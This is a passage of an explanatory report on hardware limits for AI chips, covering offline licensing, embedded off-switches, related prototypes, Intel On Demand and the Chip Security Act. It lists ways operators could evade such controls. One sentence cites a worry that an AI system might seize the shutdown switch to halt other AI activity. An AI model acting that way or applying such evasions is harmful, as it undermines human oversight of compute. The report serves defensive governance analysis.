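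Progress on prototypes has been slow. The flexHEG memo set a goal of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and colleagues were building a proof of concept from standard parts for under $5,000 a unit, though they did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that measured power from outside the chip. A year later, Ansari wrote that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG design or the embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attack.

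## Could a meter enforce a limit on use?

A meter could enforce a limit if the chip stopped working once it had used up its allowance. Researchers call this offline licensing, because the chip checks its own licence without a live connection to the verifier. An operator that broke off contact could use its chips only until their last licences ran out. Researchers have published several designs, but no known AI chip implements one. NVIDIA opposes shut-off mechanisms in its GPUs, and the Chinese government has questioned the company about them.

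### Licence, meter and throttle

Offline licensing needs a licence that sets how much work a chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that stops or slows the chip when the allowance runs out. CNAS (2024) sketched a security module that would act as the throttle by blocking any chip that lacks valid firmware or, where required, an up-to-date licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) described a simpler version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips with a firmware update.

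Each of Petrie's licences is a small file containing a number of clock cycles, a device number and a licence number. Suppose a regulator issues licence 12 to chip A417:

1. The operator sends the regulator its chips' device numbers, through a website or even by email. If the regulator approves, it writes the licence and signs it with its private key.
2. The licence travels to the data centre, perhaps through the manufacturer's servers. The route doesn't have to be secure, because any change to the file would make the signature invalid.
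3. When A417 starts up or finishes its previous allowance, it looks for a new licence in its storage. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of its firmware. It also checks that the licence is for A417, that its number is higher than any the chip has used before, and that the allowance is a sensible number and not, for example, a negative one.
4. The chip records that it has used licence 12, then adds the allowance to its meter.
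5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle.
6. At zero, the chip halts and looks for a licence with a higher number. If it finds none, it sends an error message and refuses to do any more computing.

The chip records the licence number before it starts work so that an operator can't use up the allowance, cut the power, and present the same licence again. The main checks each prevent a different kind of misuse:

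| Check | Misuse it prevents | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's signature | Forging a licence or increasing its allowance | Theft of the regulator's key |
| Device number | Using one licence on thousands of chips | A device number that the operator can change |
| Rising licence number | Using one licence repeatedly | Storage that the operator can restore to an older state |
| Manufacturer's signature on the firmware, and a minimum version number | Running firmware that does not check licences | A flaw in approved firmware, or theft of the manufacturer's key |

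The record of used licences needs protected storage, because an operator could restore ordinary flash memory to an older copy. Petrie suggests using eFuses, tiny links that the chip can break but not repair. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it had 100 and broke one for each licence, 30-day licences could keep it running for about eight years, but daily licences would use up the fuses in just over three months.

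In this design, a chip also loses the rest of its allowance when it is switched off. An honest operator that had to restart a chip halfway through a 30-day licence would lose 15 days' use and another fuse. The regulator could issue spare licences for such cases, but a dishonest operator could hoard them.

If a chip has no suitable storage, it could instead generate a request containing a random number each time it starts, and wait for the regulator to sign it. Old licences would then be useless, but every restart would require a new signature from the regulator.

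### What happens if the operator goes silent

If a chip stops sending reports under ordinary reporting, the verifier has to work out what it has been doing. Offline licensing makes the chip stop working unless the operator obtains another licence, so an operator who withholds reports eventually loses the use of the chip.

In the earlier example, 2,000 chips stopped reporting and performed 6.2 × 10^24 hidden operations in 90 days. If each chip had just started a 30-day licence when its reports stopped, the chips would have halted after about 2.1 × 10^24 operations in total. An operator that had saved two more licences for each chip could still have run them for the full 90 days.

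To discourage hoarding, Petrie suggests that the regulator require signed evidence that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing it more. Each renewal would then also be a reporting deadline. If inspectors found some chips missing, the regulator could stop renewing their licences without first locating the chips.

Enforcing a limit depends on the chip's ability to stop itself. An operator might try to prevent this by tampering with the wires that carry readings to the meter, running programs in a way that avoids the check on the remaining allowance, or disabling the throttle. Petrie suggests comparing several meters and cancelling the allowance if their readings differ. Designers could also tie the check to an operation the chip performs constantly and cannot easily do without.

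According to Petrie, physical attacks on a firmware-based design might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. NVIDIA publicly describes the H100 as having signed firmware and protection against loading older versions, which suggests that the chip already has the most important security features. In 2024 Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months.

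Petrie suggests persuading owners to update their existing chips by making the update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in later purchases, but neither incentive would probably sway a smuggler.

### What an allowance of clock cycles buys

A regulator that wanted to license a chip for 30 days of continuous use at 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, would calculate the allowance as:

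30 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.7 × 10^9 cycles per second ≈ 4.4 × 10^15 cycles

The amount of arithmetic this buys depends on how the operator uses the chip. Suppose that at this clock speed the chip has a peak of 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Across the normal range of utilisation for training, one licence would allow:

| Utilisation | Operations with 16-bit numbers | Operations with 8-bit numbers |
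|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 × 10^20 | 1.0 × 10^21 |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10^21 | 2.1 × 10^21 |
| 60% | 1.6 × 10^21 | 3.1 × 10^21 |

The highest figure is six times the lowest, so a cycle allowance is an imprecise way to enforce a limit on operations. To be sure a cluster of 100,000 chips stayed below the EU's 10^25 threshold, a regulator would have to assume that every chip did 8-bit arithmetic at its peak rate. Each chip's allowance would last about 14 hours. A cluster that used 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation would stop after 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

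Petrie chose clock cycles anyway, for four reasons. Cycles are the closest measure to time in use, which is easy to write rules about. The design is meant to enable or disable a chip, not to control its work precisely. Every AI chip can count cycles. And a chip probably has several clocks, so it could compare them to detect tampering.

These reasons make sense for export controls, the purpose of Petrie's design. When deciding whether a company may use a chip at all, it matters little whether the chip is working at 20% or 60% of its peak. A legal threshold on training counts operations, so the allowance would work better there as a reporting deadline than as a precise cap.

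Even as a deadline, the allowance would run out on a date that depended on the chip's clock speed. A chip running at 1.275 gigahertz, the lowest speed that Kimpson and colleagues recorded in one of their A100 experiments, would take 40 days to use up the same allowance. After the regulator stopped issuing licences, an operator could therefore keep a chip licensed for longer by slowing its clock.

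### Thousands of checks inside the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a later paper by Petrie, proposes distributing the licence check among thousands of small security blocks to avoid the firmware design's single point of failure. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or sending data down one of two paths, and stops performing it when the block's allowance reaches zero. An attacker would have to restore most or all of the blocks' functions without damaging the surrounding circuits.

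The licensing process is stricter than in the firmware design. Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip is switched on. The block generates its own nonce and accepts only a licence signed for that nonce, so the operator can't save licences for use after a restart. It needs only the regulator's public key, which is built into its wiring, so taking the chip apart would not reveal a secret that could forge licences. The allowance falls by one for each operation the block authorises, rather than for each clock cycle.

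The number of messages would be large but probably manageable. One of the paper's calculations assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block each day, so for 100,000 chips the regulator would have to sign 200 million licences a day, or about 2,300 a second. The paper estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces at a time. Operators of isolated data centres might worry that a message of that size could also carry stolen data.

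The paper's main threat is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The project might try to disturb a chip's voltage to make it skip a check, but this would have to work against thousands of separate circuits. It might also write programs that use only the parts of the chip without security blocks. To prevent this, designers would have to check that every path for data or arithmetic passed through several security blocks.

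The paper also proposes mixing several kinds of block, so that one mathematical breakthrough could not unlock the whole chip. One kind uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, which the regulator also holds, and each licence must supply 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years of roughly monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50. At one guess a second, that would take about a year.

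The paper reports no prototype or test of the off-switch, but two smaller projects have tested some related ideas in other kinds of hardware.

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a gate that controls an accelerator on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. The gate releases a job only if a separate authority has approved it and its number is higher than that of any job the gate has already accepted. In tests on hardware running a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that had been changed or sent a second time. The check added about ten microseconds per job, or about two milliseconds for one pass of the model, which required 210 jobs.

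The experiment supports using rising numbers to prevent repeated approvals, but WADJET is not a usage meter. A reset erases the gate's key and its memory of past jobs, so El-Hadedy assumes that untrusted software cannot reset it. El-Hadedy also leaves physical attacks out of scope. An AI chip's owner could attempt both a reset and a physical attack.

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, adds a shut-off circuit to two GPU designs. When the circuit receives an authenticated message, it disables or slows the GPU. It rejects copies of old messages. Checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or less than a microsecond at 1.7 gigahertz. Forzani estimates the circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

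Forzani's switch needs a message to turn the chip off, while the embedded off-switch needs one to keep it on. A hostile operator could therefore keep Forzani's GPU running by blocking messages. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* rejects shut-off messages because there is no reliable way to send one to a chip in an unknown location, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet.

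### Limits in the operator's own software

A limit is much weaker if the operator's monitoring software enforces it. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence only monitors GPUs. Even if NVIDIA added an allowance to the software, an operator could remove it and keep using the chips.

NVIDIA can still put commercial pressure on operators. In November 2026 it began requiring new cloud partners in South-East Asia to use Fleet Intelligence, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). It then announced a wider requirement for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service covers more than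 100,000 GPUs, but that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for refusing it. NVIDIA could presumably withhold partner status or future sales, but chips it had already delivered would keep working.

Cloud companies can enforce limits on their customers with ordinary software, because the customers usually don't control it. A provider can restrict a customer's access to chips or suspend the account. Ansari considers this the only enforcement method that is ready for use, but notes that customers can move to providers in countries with weaker rules, and that it doesn't work on companies that own their chips.

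Another approach is to put the limit inside protected software that the operator needs for some other reason. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration with the start-up Mithril Security in which one party leases an AI model to another. The model runs on the borrower's computer inside an enclave that reports how much the borrower uses the model and includes an off-switch. If the borrower removed the enclave, they would lose access to the model. But the limit applies only to that model, so the borrower could still use the chip to run anything else. The demonstration used CPUs, and the institute warned that the system was not ready for deployment because of its performance and its vulnerability to certain hardware attacks.

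### Intel On Demand

Intel has already sold Xeon server processors with licensed features and a built-in usage record, under a programme called Intel On Demand (originally Software Defined Silicon). Customers could pay to activate circuits that were on the chip but switched off, either permanently for a single fee or under a licence that charged for use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, the features included SGX and several accelerators for specialised tasks.

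Technical documentation from Intel (2022) describes a system much like the first half of Petrie's. Each licence contains its own identification number, the processor's inventory number and a list of features. The processor authenticates the licence before changing its configuration, and the customer must then fully restart the machine to activate the feature (Linux kernel documentation, 2022).

The meter recorded time, keeping a separate count for each feature, normally in seconds, and a reference count of how long the processor had been powered up. Intel describes the reference count as always increasing. Each count can use up to 32 bits, enough to count seconds for about 136 years, but an AI chip's operation counter would need many more bits. It is unclear from the published format whether a feature's count rises whenever the feature is active or only while a program is using it.

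A customer's software could read the record, which Intel calls a meter certificate. On request, the processor could sign a hash of the storage area that held the record. The recipient could hash the copy it had received and compare the two hashes, so it did not have to trust the operator to copy the record accurately. A secure meter would produce a similar signed report, but it would measure arithmetic instead of time spent on particular features.

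Unlike offline licensing, On Demand has no field in its published licence format for a maximum amount of use. David Box, the Intel engineer who submitted the Linux code for reading the record, wrote that it supported On Demand's "consumption model", which suggests that its purpose was billing. A customer needed a licence to activate a feature, but there is no sign that the meter would switch the feature off after a set number of hours.

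Intel appears to have abandoned the programme. It archived the public code repository in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website, with little public explanation, according to TechRadar. Customers had objected to paying extra for circuits inside processors they had already bought. Tom's Hardware doubts that On Demand ever became popular. The programme shows that a manufacturer can build licensing and signed metering into a commercial processor, but if few customers used it, it offers little evidence of how well these features would resist an owner determined to bypass them.

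### NVIDIA's cryptocurrency-mining limiter

In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying large numbers of its gaming GPUs, NVIDIA released cards that slowed down when they detected mining but ran games normally. Miners later defeated the limiter.

NVIDIA's mining limiter shows the risk of limits that depend on recognising a workload. An owner could try to disguise mining as another workload or disable the throttle. A licence that covers all the chip's work avoids the first problem because it needs no workload detector. Petrie therefore expected the changes for offline licensing to be simpler than NVIDIA's.

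The throttle would still need protection. Owners of the gaming cards could experiment on their own hardware for as long as they liked, and had a financial reason to do so. A weakness in shared firmware can affect every card that runs it, so once one owner finds an attack, others can copy it. Offline licensing in firmware would face the same problem, probably with better-funded attackers.

### The dispute over remote shutdown

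A regulator could disable a licensed chip by refusing to renew its licence, without sending the chip a command. Supporters see this as a major advantage. Petrie argues that stolen chips would soon stop working, that smugglers would have to lie to the regulator to keep theirs running, and that governments could delay licences if a new AI system proved very dangerous. Licensing might also help manufacturers if governments then allowed them to sell chips to customers that export rules currently exclude.

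*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise recommends requiring chips to obtain periodic authorisation. It says such features would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but could not replace export controls. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a more ambitious off switch that could halt dangerous AI development internationally. It leaves open who would control the switch and which AI capabilities would justify using it.

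On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. A few days later, NVIDIA said publicly that its GPUs did not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. The company argued that such features would give hackers weaknesses to exploit and would damage trust in American technology.

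NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this position, since foreign customers may not want chips that another government can disable, but the security argument is still serious. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* supports the technology, but lists two potentially disastrous attacks on the regulator. An attacker could steal the signing key and issue unlimited licences, or destroy every copy of the key and permanently disable all the chips that depend on it.

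The paper recommends keeping backup copies of the key in protected hardware in different places, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Petrie's earlier paper suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from two-thirds of them. The choice affects the risk of both theft and lockout. Suppose there are three regulators, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing its key to a thief and a 1% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign:

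| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can issue licences | Chance that nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the only regulator | 1% | 1% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring two of the three signatures greatly reduces both risks. The figures assume the regulators' problems are independent. If the regulators belonged to allied governments, a political dispute could lead two of them to refuse at the same time. A country outside the alliance might then find the arrangement no more reassuring than a single regulator.

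*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also asks how to protect the switch from human hackers and from an AI system that might use it to shut down other AI activities. An attacker who controlled the licensing system could use the switch without defeating the chips' own security.

Chips could also lock out honest operators by accident. A flaw in a security block could stop a legitimate chip, and a network failure could prevent licences from arriving. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests making each licence last for days, and preparing to deliver replacements by satellite or on physical storage. But longer licences would slow an emergency shutdown. If they lasted 30 days, a regulator might have to wait a month for every chip to stop, even if no operator had hoarded licences.

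After a power cut, all the blocks in the embedded design would restart with an allowance of zero, so the whole data centre would need new licences before it could resume work, possibly while its network connection was also down. Petrie's firmware design could restart with licences stored in advance, though storing them would also make it easier to evade a halt.

Governments that wanted only a temporary halt could avoid licensing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes unplugging whole data centres or particular servers. Inspectors or cameras could confirm that the equipment was off, and the site's power draw would provide further evidence. Unplugging a whole site would also stop any other important computing there. This method needs no new chips and involves no signing key that could be stolen, but it would work only at sites that the verifier knew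 about and could monitor.

### The Chip Security Act

As of early December 2026, the U.S. Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but had not yet passed. It mainly concerns where exported chips are, not how much computing they do.

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to combat smuggling to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad within a year of the act becoming law. The mechanism would also have to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern, as far as practicable with techniques feasible when the act becomes law.

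The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic inspections. Another option is to estimate a chip's location from signals it sends. The department would choose the method, so the law might not lead to any change in the chips. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, warns that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, which would let an operator move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived.

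The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA representatives had said they could implement the measures. Foster said they had never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. His account concerns tracking, so it doesn't show that NVIDIA considers usage limits feasible or acceptable.

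Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported from unnamed sources that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include the bill in the annual defence package on 3 December. Both chambers still had to vote on the package, which Eastland said Congress had passed every year for half a century. The version of the bill Eastland described would require location tracking or inventory monitoring.

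Neither account of the bill mentions a requirement to count operations, limit use or disable a chip. The law might still lead to such proposals. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported in March that the committee's version directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against the misuse, theft and unauthorised transfer of American chips.
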